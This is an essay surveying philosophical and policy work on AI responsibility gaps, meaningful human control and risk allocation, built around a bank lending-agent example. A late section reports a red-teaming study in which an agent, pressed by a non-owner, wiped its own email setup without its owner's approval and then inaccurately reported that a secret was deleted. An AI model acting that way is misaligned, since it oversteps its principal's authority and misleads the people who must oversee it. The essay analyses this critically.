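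Compensation is the easiest of these to arrange. Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant should have foreseen the harm, which is hard when a machine has learned to do something new. But the legal philosopher John Danaher points out in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that the law can drop that requirement through strict liability, make one party pay for harm another causes, or pay victims from a social insurance fund.

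Deterrence requires someone who expects to lose by causing harm, such as a company that must pay damages regardless of fault. Unlike the threat of blame for carelessness, this liability also gives the company a reason to consider whether even a carefully run system is worth using. Damages may have less effect on a manager whose bonus doesn't depend on them, so fear of blame can still add some deterrence. But if everyone has already taken proper care, there is no carelessness to deter.

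To get an explanation, the owners need someone who knows what happened and has a duty to tell them. *Responsibility gaps* lists explanations and apologies among the things victims may struggle to get when no one is accountable. But the bank can owe and give an explanation even if it was not at fault.

Resentment is different because it responds to wrongdoing. It makes no sense to resent a car for breaking down, and *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (Tollon, 2022) argues that the same detachment is appropriate towards AI systems. So if nobody did wrong, an owner's resentment has no proper target. *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2022) asks whether people should satisfy the desire to blame in such cases or overcome it. It notes that blaming can help people defend the values they share, so the answer may differ between uses of AI.

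### The retribution gap

Danaher expects the desire to blame to persist. His argument runs as follows:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment, and many moral and legal philosophers think they are right to.
2. Robots will cause more and more harm as people use them for more tasks.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or the people who make them.
4. Often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
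5. So the desire for retribution will often have no deserving target.

He calls this mismatch the retribution gap. To support the first premise, he cites evidence that all human societies punish, that people in experiments punish those who break group norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they fit the punishment to what the wrongdoer deserves more than to what would deter others. After the 2008 financial crisis, fines for banks left much of the public unsatisfied, and many people called for individual bankers to suffer.

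That evidence is about human wrongdoers. The participants in the bank-hacking experiment were quite willing to blame an AI system, but they only gave ratings, which don't show whether blaming it would have satisfied them. Danaher's claim that blaming a machine would not satisfy people is a plausible prediction.

The fourth premise depends on a strict standard. Danaher reserves retributive blame for people who intend harm, or who are reckless or grossly negligent. By that standard, the manager who cut the bank's weekly check from fifty files to thirty is not a fitting target. The standard is reasonable if the punishment is prison. But people also blame one another more mildly for ordinary carelessness, and if mild blame counts, there are fewer cases with no one to blame. Danaher adds that even where some fault remains, it may be divided among so many team members that each person's share is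 far smaller than the harm.

A strict believer in retribution could reply that nothing is wrong, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries that when people want a culprit and there isn't one, they may punish a scapegoat. In 1946 the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. Some writers want a similar rule of command responsibility for the heads of robotics companies, and Danaher warns that it could lead to similar verdicts.

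Manufacturers could also steer blame towards their machines. Danaher cites experiments in which people held a robot less responsible when it looked less human or when it explained what it was doing. A company that wanted its robot to take the blame would have a reason to design it to look human and not explain its actions. If courts keep finding that nobody deserves punishment, people may also lose trust in the law and seek revenge themselves. Danaher also sees an opportunity here for reformers who want the justice system to focus on reducing harm.

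All these dangers come from how people react when there is no one to blame, so a good explanation might reduce them. An owner who learns why the agent refused her, and sees that the bank has fixed the problem, has less reason to look for a scapegoat, though she may still want one.

### When a gap is welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may have good reasons for saving the younger and still feel that she has failed the older.

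To explain why that feeling persists, Danaher borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone who thinks he married on a Friday will drop the belief when a calendar shows it was a Saturday. But someone who wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York, and chooses Aruba, may still regret missing New York. Williams thought conflicts of duty were like the second case. Some philosophers disagree, saying the weightier duty cancels the other. Danaher replies that most reasonable people are unsure how to rank their values, so the burden remains even if a correct ranking exists.

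According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They may persuade themselves that there is no real conflict, which is comforting but false. They may face the choice and accept responsibility for it, which develops their moral character but exposes them to guilt and unfair blame. Or they may delegate it, which often moves the distress to someone else. Facebook, for example, employs thousands of people to review offensive and often traumatising posts so that its users don't have to see them. A machine feels no distress, so delegating the choice to one could spare everyone that distress, as long as people don't then hold a person responsible for the choice.

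The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who let a machine divide a hospital's budget remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with the case of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. They can be right to ask him no matter how he divides the field, because they ask so that they no longer have to decide.

Another objection is that companies will use machines for "agency laundering", hiding their part in a decision by passing it through an algorithm. When critics found antisemitic advertising on Facebook, the company pointed to the complexity of its recommendation system, though it controlled the system and earned money from the advertisements. Before anyone delegates a choice, Danaher would require an open discussion to establish that the choice is really tragic and that delegating it is worth the loss of agency.

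His arbitrator, however, is a person who can tell the farmers why he put the boundary where he did. Danaher suggests that with tragic choices it can be an advantage if a machine does not reveal how it weighed the considerations, since explicit trade-offs bring the burden back. Sparing a doctor guilt and blame may be welcome in such cases, but the hospital should still give its reasons to the family of the patient who died. It could do both by writing and publishing its rules for such cases in advance and having a machine apply them. The doctor at the bedside would then have no choice to regret, and the family could still ask the hospital to defend the rules. Those who wrote the rules would carry some of the burden, but they could share it and would not have a dying patient in front of them.

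Few lending decisions are tragic. A bank can usually lend to both of two sound businesses, and refusing one because of a misleading pattern is just a mistake.

### Königs's challenges and Champagne's reply

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, thinks people worry too much about responsibility gaps. He defines a gap as a case in which a system's autonomy makes it unjust to blame anyone for what the system did. On this definition, a gap can exist even if nobody is demanding a culprit.

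He first challenges people who believe in responsibility gaps to say when the gaps occur. An engineer who releases an unpredictable self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is plainly to blame if it injures someone. Believers must therefore either claim that a machine's autonomy excuses carelessness and malice, which is absurd, or say that gaps arise only when people have been careful. But careful people are usually also blameless when an ordinary machine causes harm, so he asks what autonomy excuses that would otherwise be blameworthy.

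Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a gap suggests one answer. On his definition, a machine creates a gap when nobody is responsible for what it does, but a person who did the same thing would have been. Königs objects that the comparison is unclear, because the person might or might not have had an excuse. The objection is fair in the case of the valley, where a human clerk could have made the same honest mistake. It is less convincing in the case of Sparrow's aircraft, which bombs surrendering soldiers, because it is hard to think of an excuse for a pilot who recognised the surrender and attacked anyway.

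Königs's second challenge is to explain why a responsibility gap would matter. One worry is that people will stop taking care if nobody is responsible for what machines do. He replies that anyone whose carelessness or malice leads a machine to cause harm is still to blame, so people are still under pressure to be careful. He also rejects the worry that autonomous weapons would break the moral rules for fighting a war.

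His reply about incentives is right but incomplete, because blame deters people only if others can detect their carelessness. Suppose a developer keeps no record of whether it tested the lending agent for misleading regional patterns. After the refusals in the valley, nobody can tell whether the developer was careful, so it had little reason to fear blame for carelessness. Requiring developers to keep such records would remedy this.

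Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, answers that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition. He thinks that accepting that responsibility is missing and not minding makes as little sense as calling an event a calamity and adding that it doesn't bother anyone. Königs anticipated this reply and says that if the word "gap" implies a problem, he denies that there are any gaps. Champagne would count that denial as progress, but it changes only the wording. The owners in the valley still need to know whether they lack anything that someone should provide.

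Champagne's more substantial objection is that nobody can foresee what a truly autonomous machine will decide, whereas Königs wants the engineer to do more to foresee and limit the risks. Champagne compares such a machine to a cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cowboys who choose their own direction. He doubts that we could justly hold a police officer who fired it responsible for where the bullets went.

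We could at least blame an officer who knew about the bullets and fired them into a crowd. Champagne himself says that nobody has yet built a truly autonomous machine, and that people can refuse to release one or demand answers from anyone who does. Developers can test today's systems, limit their permissions and switch them off, so they can take the care that Königs asks for.

### Taking responsibility by saying so

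Even if nobody is to blame for a harm, someone could volunteer to answer for it. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior officer should accept blame in advance for whatever an army's autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding the post. Maximilian Kiener (2025), who defends a different account of taking responsibility, objects that blame is appropriate only when someone is at fault. An officer who was careless is to blame whether or not she accepted it in advance, and accepting blame cannot make her blameworthy if she was not careless, just as people do not become hateful by announcing that they are.

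Kiener thinks people can, however, make themselves answerable. He regards this as a "normative power", an ability to change what people owe one another by communicating the intention to do so. Promising is the most familiar example. When a man promises to help his friend move house, he takes on a duty, and the friend can hold him to it or release him from it. In the same way, a bank manager could tell the owners in the valley that she will answer for the refusals. She would then owe them an explanation, and perhaps an apology, further help and steps to prevent the same thing happening again.

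Kiener bases this power on the interests of both sides. Victims want someone to owe them an explanation, not just to receive one. This duty is a way of acknowledging that they have suffered more than bad luck for an insurer to process. It also gives them a say in what happens next, because they can insist on an answer or let the matter drop. People involved in causing the harm have an interest in being able to help and to repair the relationship.

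Only people who took part in developing or using the system have this power. A stranger who offered to take responsibility would have little to explain and might insult the victims. The offer is worth most from someone who was close to the harm and whose contribution mattered. It can come before or after the harm.

The main limit is that people may not volunteer. Kiener thinks they have a duty to do so when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully answer for it. An organisation could also make answerability a condition of certain jobs. This is fairer than making people accept blame in advance, because having to explain oneself is a much lighter burden than punishment.

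Kiener argues that volunteering to explain can be valuable even if victims' need for an explanation already obliges whoever has the information to provide it, because a promise makes that duty more definite. The victims also learn whom to ask, which is useful when hundreds of people worked on the system.

Someone who takes responsibility in Kiener's sense therefore volunteers for blame and also takes on duties that she can meet or fail to meet. But being involved does not guarantee that she is able to meet them. If the bank gives the role to a junior employee who cannot read the agent's records or reopen a file, she can do little more than listen to the owners' complaints and apologise. To be really answerable, she needs access to the evidence and the authority to change something.

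Duties of this kind are owed to particular people. Statements, promises and orders also create commitments between a speaker and a listener. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating a chatbot as someone's proxy does not settle who bears these commitments. If the lending agent tells a baker that it will review her case in June, she can rely on that promise only if somebody at the bank takes it over.

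Kiener argues elsewhere, in *AI and Responsibility*, that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because people can be answerable without being at fault. One of Bernard Williams's examples supports this. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, yet most people would be appalled if he drove away without a word to the parents. If the same applies to AI, the bank and the developer owed the owners an answer from the start, and volunteering mainly settles who will give it.

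### Sharing responsibility in medicine

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose that hospitals and developers divide such duties. They imagine a radiologist who suspects a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues think the system's opacity leaves four duties that no one is clearly able to fulfil, and they assign each to the people best placed to take it on.

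| Duty | Who should take it on |
|---|---|
| Anticipating the system's errors and preventing harm from them | The developer |
| Explaining to patients how it reached its result | The hospital and its clinicians |
| Answering for harm afterwards | The hospital and its clinicians |
| Preventing the same error from happening again | The developer |

In this case, the radiologist would tell the family why he had not recommended a biopsy and apologise. The hospital might help with their financial losses, and the developer would study the error and adjust the system. Lang and colleagues give a real example of correction. In 2012 a New York hospital wrongly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who soon died of sepsis. The hospital then introduced a new discharge policy with extra checklists, a change that Lang and colleagues think it owed to the boy's family as well as to its future patients.

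Lang and colleagues argue that people who are not to blame should still accept these duties because they knowingly chose a system that would sometimes fail in ways nobody could explain. The paper calls their situation "forced supererogation", a term from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. It means that nobody could blame these people for not taking on the duties, but refusing would still be wrong.

The radiologist may not have been blameless, however. He could have recommended a biopsy on his own suspicion alone, and the hospital could have made this a rule. In tests, a Google system for reading mammograms did better on average than American radiologists but missed a cancer that all six radiologists found. Lang and colleagues doubt that asking a second doctor to settle disagreements between a radiologist and the AI will help much as AI improves, since the second doctor may make the same mistake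 as the first. But under a rule that suspicion from either the radiologist or the AI is enough for a biopsy, nobody has to settle who is right.

Another difficulty is that a doctor cannot take on a duty to explain how an opaque system reached its result, because, as Lang and colleagues accept, people can have only duties they are able to fulfil. He can explain why he relied on the system, how often it is wrong and what else he could have done. That would be an honest answer to the family, but it would not explain why the system classified this tumour as benign.

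Lang and colleagues also suggest that someone can take on responsibility by saying "it was my fault", even if he is not convinced that it was. If he was not at fault, he is volunteering for blame, which Kiener objects to, and he may mislead the family about what happened. The other duties have more substance, since a hospital can pay and a developer can test and retrain. But a company is unlikely to volunteer for them if refusing is considered wrong but blameless and carries no other penalty. A hospital could protect itself and its patients by writing these duties into the contract before it buys the system.

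### Responsibility for everyone in the network

Floridi's "faultless responsibility" would make everyone who contributed to a harm fully responsible, whether or not they volunteered. He intends it for serious harms that people and machines cause together through actions that are each harmless or trivial. In the valley, that would include everyone from the engineers who switched on continuous learning to the manager who reduced the checks.

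The theory would be unjust as a rule about blame. A borrower whose repayments helped train the agent also contributed to the refusals, but she did nothing wrong and could not have known. The theory is more plausible as a way of distributing active responsibility. If the engineers and the manager both expect to answer for the whole outcome, each has a reason to find out what the other is doing.

But giving everyone full responsibility can also lead each person to wait for somebody else to act, and it does not tell the owners whom to call. The bank and the developer would still have to divide the tasks, as Lang and colleagues do for hospitals. Assigning responsibility to people who have no power to change anything, such as a clerk who cannot alter the agent's settings, does not help either and only exposes them to criticism.

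### Making the machine responsible

The remaining possibility is to hold the machine responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. Lawmakers could similarly make an AI agent subject to penalties without giving it the right to vote or deciding whether it has feelings.

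Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Then it causes harm, and the victims can find nobody to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so the law allows a claim against the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear in court to settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software in the same way.

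This works with ships because they are valuable and their owners want them back. An AI agent may have no money, and another copy of it can start work elsewhere while the court holds the first. Leibo and colleagues address part of this problem by proposing that each agent have a stable identity, perhaps through official registration or a cryptographic address, so that a court could find it. The law would also have to require the agent to hold enough money or insurance to pay for the harm it might cause.

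Supporters of AI personhood often compare such agents to corporations, which are legal persons without feelings. But a corporation has staff who can carry out a court's orders. If a judge ordered the lending agent to stop penalising businesses for changing banks, somebody would have to make sure the software complied. Punishing the agent would probably not satisfy its victims' anger either. Danaher notes that people are generally unsatisfied when only the corporation is punished.

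The more serious objection is that personhood for machines would protect the people behind them. An essay on AIhub argues that calling a machine a moral agent because it can operate independently lets people deflect responsibility. Legal personhood could make this worse, because a bank could set up its lending agent as a separate legal person with a small account, keep the profits, and tell the owners in the valley to sue the agent.

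Lawmakers could prevent this by letting victims claim against the agent without giving up any claim against its developer or deployer. Being able to claim against the agent would help most in the case of the ownerless agent, where there may be no other defendant. It would add little in the valley, where the owners already know which bank refused them.

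## How much control responsibility requires

A bank can decide who will answer for its lending agent before it switches the agent on. But this is only a formality unless the bank keeps enough control over the agent for a person to be responsible for what it does. If that required someone to make or approve every decision, the bank would lose most of what it gained by delegating. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that responsibility does not require a person to make or approve every decision, and propose two other conditions.

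The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that people rather than computers should control decisions to use lethal force, and so stay morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle, but officials and engineers had no detailed account of what it required. Having a person present is not enough, because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light goes on takes part in every attack but may know nothing about the target.

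Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it can respond to good reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so his behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both requirements to fit it.

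### Tracking

Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software lies between a person and the final effect. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a woman is watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While she makes coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, which Federer also won. She comes back, sees him serving for the match and switches off, sure that he is champion. Play then resumes and he wins. Her belief is true, but she would have believed it even if he had lost, so she did not know it.

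A machine can be right by luck in a similar way. In another of their examples, a program learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and makes no mistakes, but only because it relies on snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs it learned from. It would call a husky in snow a wolf. The lending agent had the same fault in the valley, where it relied on a change of bank.

The system has to track people's reasons as well as the facts. A weapon that checks a target for children must detect them if they are there and not report them if they aren't. If the people there turn out to be young men carrying explosives, and this changes what the commander has reason to do, the weapon's behaviour must change too.

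### Tracing

Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet two requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may rightly hold those effects against her.

Philosophers usually trace responsibility for a person's conduct to her own earlier choice, as with the driver who had epilepsy and drove anyway. When an automated system is involved, responsibility can trace back to other people. Aircraft have systems that steer them away from a collision, and in a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system. He should therefore find out before he flies whether his cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and did not, he may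 be responsible for a crash that he could no longer prevent. If he did check, and the crash resulted from faulty design or maintenance, the people who did that work may be responsible.

This also gives designers a duty to make such checks possible. Before the loan officer relies on her agent, she should find out whether she can see what its refusals are based on and whether she can stop them. The developer should not make this unduly hard to find out.

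### Control at a distance

Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Mark Roorda instead thinks nobody needs to take part in the attack itself if the commanders who chose the weapon followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven side with Roorda on the principle, because neither of their conditions, tracking and tracing, depends on how close anyone is to the machine when it acts. Tracking depends on how the system would respond if things were different, and tracing depends on what people understand about the system and their own position.

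People can also improve tracking by changing the machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. A bank could restrict its agent to small loans for firms with several years of accounts, and leave unusual cases to its staff.

However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think that existing military procedures guarantee enough control. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon:

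- how its range, accuracy and explosive power compare with those of weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be nearby
- whether it can comply with the law of war in that particular place
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision
- whether her staff could switch it off at once
- whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over
- how well trained its operators are

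A regulation can make the general responsible for all this even if she is unable to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also agreed with the critics that the robots of 2018 could not track the considerations that matter on an open battlefield.

Control at a distance therefore takes a lot of work, most of it before the machine acts. Delegation still saves time because the same work covers many decisions. If the loan officer spends two months learning where her agent goes wrong and adjusting her policy to account for those errors, that work applies to thousands of files, at least until the agent or the local economy changes.

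### One condition without the other

Suppose a bank buys an agent that treats every applicant as a fair and experienced lender would, and would adapt sensibly if the facts changed. Nobody at the bank knows how it does this or where it might fail, and its developer has closed down. The agent meets the tracking condition, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say it is not under meaningful human control, however good its decisions are. Applicants have nothing to complain about yet, but if the agent's decisions got worse, nobody would be well placed to notice or would think it was their job to look.

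Tracing can also fail when each person meets only half of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility, but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody means to misuse it, and between them the two groups know everything they need to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

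That verdict seems too generous to the programmers. They could easily have worked out that people would blame them for keeping quiet about the limits, and the definition requires only that someone be in a position to understand this. If that is enough, the programmers satisfy the condition and there is no gap. If someone must actually accept responsibility, there is a gap, but careless people could then escape responsibility by never thinking about their role. The less demanding reading is fairer for assigning blame afterwards, but the stricter one is more useful beforehand, because only people who know that a task is theirs are likely to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to serve both purposes.

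A commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, clearly meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the tracking condition holds too, because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. They accept that a system under meaningful human control can do terrible things. But their definition refers to the relevant moral reasons, and one of those was surely that civilians would die. If the weapon could not respond to that reason, it is more natural to say that tracking failed. She is just as guilty either way, which suggests that a person can be fully responsible for a system that tracks very little.

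### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons a system tracks to be human, but they set no other firm limit on whose reasons they should be. The reasons may belong to a designer or a legislator rather than the operator. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws even if its passenger is late for a flight. They accept that people who agree on the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which values the system should follow.

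An engineer might object that the tracking condition doesn't rank people's reasons when they conflict. The loan officer wants loans that customers repay, the bank wants profit, the law prohibits discrimination, and a baker applying for a loan wants fair consideration. The agent cannot always satisfy them all. The baker neither designs nor deploys the agent, so her interests count only if the law or the bank gives them weight. But the condition does require the bank to choose whose reasons the agent will follow, which gives the baker a decision she can challenge.

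Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use tracking to find people whom an investigation might overlook. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The legal process focused on the operator on board, who could have intervened. But the car was on that road because Uber wanted to develop unfinished technology in real traffic and Arizona's authorities hoped to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it fair to blame both Uber and the authorities in part, at least provisionally, and hold that both owe the victim's family and the public an explanation.

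This is a good defence against making the operator a scapegoat, though it could spread responsibility too widely. Uber's investors also hoped that testing would go quickly, and having the car on the road served that hope. Uber's managers differ from the investors because they were in a position to know what the car could not yet do and to keep it off the road. This difference concerns tracing and power over the tests, rather than whose hopes the car fulfilled.

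### Motives and good reasons

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that lead someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Several writers who have tried to turn tracking into design rules refer to intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

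Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake. The theory of responsibility behind meaningful human control explains why an addict may not be in control of taking drugs. She acts on her desires, so she responds to motivating reasons, but she is unable to respond to normative reasons, the good reasons she has to stop. If a person's control means responding to normative reasons, a machine that extends her control should respond to them too.

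Suppose the bank's loan officer wrongly believes that cafés are bad risks. An agent that tracks her motives will refuse them loans, while one that tracks good reasons will not. The café owners would prefer the second agent, but if an agent set aside her instructions whenever it calculated that she was mistaken, she would have little say left and could hardly answer for decisions she had tried to prevent. It would be better for the agent to show her that cafés repay their loans and let her change the policy. Her authority to set the policy is one of the facts a well-designed agent should take into account.

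Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns whether tracking can tell us who is responsible. It has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.

An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances. If a man should visit his mother because it would make her happy, he has an equally strong reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. If he should visit her because she is *his* mother, the reason is agent-relative. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, since everyone should do whatever produces the most happiness. If they are right, an operator and a designer have the same moral reasons, and a car that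 responds to the operator's reasons responds equally to the designer's, so tracking cannot single out either of them. Veluwenkamp concludes that meaningful human control, as its supporters first defended it, is incompatible with utilitarianism and similar theories.

He sees three possible solutions. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but that would commit them to one side of an old dispute in ethics. They could make the system track motives, which always belong to someone, but they would then lose the support of the theory they started from. Or, as he prefers, they could use only tracing, rather than tracking, to assign responsibility.

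The case of the guilty commander is another reason to prefer it, and this reason does not depend on any view about utilitarianism. We know whom to blame because she understood the weapon and chose to use it. Tracking is about whether the system behaves acceptably. A person who meets the tracing condition has a duty to make sure that her system tracks what it should, but we cannot tell from how well a system tracks whether anyone is responsible.

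*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that tracking and tracing both face a challenge when good reasons do not settle what to do. If a bank has money for one more loan, and a bakery and a bicycle shop are both good candidates in quite different ways, an agent choosing between them has no decisive reason to track, and nobody can give the loser one. Fischer and Ravizza's theory offers part of an answer. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put it, someone who knowingly decides an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. The bank could choose a rule for these cases, such as first come, first served, and answer for the rule. Otherwise the agent will break ties in some way that nobody chose, which could favour the same kind of business every time.

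### Testing what a system tracks

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people to be able to demonstrate and verify a system's responsiveness. Tracking is about what the system would do if things were different, so a tester has to vary the conditions. The bank could submit the same application under two postcodes, or change one line of the lending policy and see whether the right decisions change. Such tests can work even if nobody can interpret the system's inner workings.

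Tests cover only the differences that somebody thinks of. Testers who used only photographs of wolves in snow and huskies on grass would have passed the faulty program, and nobody at the bank thought to test what would happen if a branch closed. No system will respond correctly every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but they give no figure. A care robot, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Someone at the bank therefore has to decide how many unfair refusals are acceptable.

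Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that tracking is a property of the whole system of people and machines, so staff can respond to reasons the software misses. An agent that cannot recognise an unusual local event might still be part of a system that can, if staff check its refusals and can reverse them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are more doubtful about machines that reprogram themselves as they learn, because it may no longer be possible to show that the machines' behaviour tracks anyone's reasons.

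### The agent that reset its email

It can be hard to say who authorised an AI agent's action. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a set of agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, could talk to people in chat channels, and could run any command on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions, and everyone else was a non-owner.

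A non-owner emailed an agent called Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash revealed that there was a secret, though not what it was, and she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this, then confirmed when Ash asked her to. Ash wiped the email setup on its machine, which cut off its access to its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the email provider's website.

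In the published account, nobody who was entitled to approve the reset did so. The non-owner approved it twice, but she had no authority over the agent's email. The owner had that authority, but the account contains no approval from him. He authorised the reset at most in a very general way, by running an agent that was technically able to do it. That is not enough, just as giving a house-sitter the keys does not authorise her to knock down a wall because a neighbour asks.

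### Permissions, mandates and identity

Bounded permissions limit what an agent can do. When someone installs OpenClaw, the software that ran Ash, on a personal computer, it can by default reach all the files, passwords and services there. Shapira and colleagues used separate virtual machines so that an owner could choose which services to open to an agent, for example by letting it read a calendar but not change it. Limits work best when something other than the agent enforces them. If the bank's payment system rejects any loan above £50,000, an applicant can't get around the limit by persuading the agent that it doesn't apply.

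Narrow permissions also make the tracing condition easier to meet. The loan officer cannot foresee everything an agent with full access to the bank's computers might try. If the agent can only read applications, approve small loans and pass files to her, she has far fewer possible actions to understand.

Signed mandates are meant to record what someone wants an agent to do, since permissions show only what it can do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. If the shopper is present, she digitally signs for the basket of goods her agent has assembled. If she won't be there, she signs her conditions in advance, such as what to buy and the most she will pay, and the agent can complete a purchase that meets them. The signature lets a shop or bank check that nobody has changed the terms since she signed. A lender could do something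 similar by having the loan officer sign each version of her policy and attaching the version number to every decision.

Mandates are of little use unless others can tell which agent they are dealing with and whom it acts for. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST, the American standards agency, announced an initiative in February 2026 that made agent identity, authorisation and security priorities for new standards. An agent also needs to identify the people who give it instructions. A name displayed in a chat window does not prove authority, and an agent that follows instructions from anyone who writes to it can act for the wrong person even when its own identity has been verified.

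Finally, a log can record what people asked for and what the agent did. Each of these measures produces useful evidence, but none of them settles who is responsible.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What the agent was able to do | Whether anyone wanted it done |
| Signed mandate | That someone with the right key approved these terms | Whether she understood them, and whether they were hers to approve |
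| Agent identity | Which agent acted, and for whom it was registered | Whose instructions it was following |
| Log | Which messages and actions came in what order | Why the agent acted, and whether its own reports were true |

The record of Ash's conversations is good evidence that the non-owner approved the reset twice. Ash's report that the secret was gone shows only what Ash said, and the owner disproved it by looking in the mailbox. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study could also change any file in their workspaces, including their own instructions. A log that an agent can edit is weak evidence of what the agent did, so an organisation should keep its records where the agent cannot edit them.

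Signed records narrow a dispute over an agent's purchase, but a person still has to judge who was at fault. Suppose a man signs a mandate for two concert tickets at no more than £100 each, and his agent buys two non-refundable seats behind a pillar. The mandate proves that the agent kept to his terms, but he may not have considered the view when he signed it. The mandate does not show whether he should have, whether the app should have asked him about it, or whether the seller misled the agent.

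### Naming a risk owner

An organisation can also decide in advance who is to answer for a risk. The European Union has a code of practice for the developers of general-purpose AI models, part of which covers the management of large-scale, or systemic, risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the part about who does this work. Developers must define and allocate four responsibilities:

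- Risk oversight: supervising how the company deals with risk.
- Risk ownership: managing the risks themselves.
- Risk support and monitoring: helping the people who manage the risks, and keeping watch on how it goes.
- Risk assurance: checking that the arrangements are adequate, and reporting on this to those at the top.

The company must describe the allocation in its safety framework. It must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, and promote a culture in which they take a balanced approach to risk. The report focuses on the allocation because it most needs clarifying, and also includes a checklist and comparisons with other safety-critical industries.

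These requirements match tracing quite closely. Someone who is allocated a risk knows that others will expect her to answer for it. Information and staff help her understand the system, and money and computing power help her address the risk. The requirement for resources is the most important safeguard against handing the job to a junior employee who lacks the power to manage the risk. Because ownership is separate from assurance, someone other than the person who manages a risk also judges how well she has managed it.

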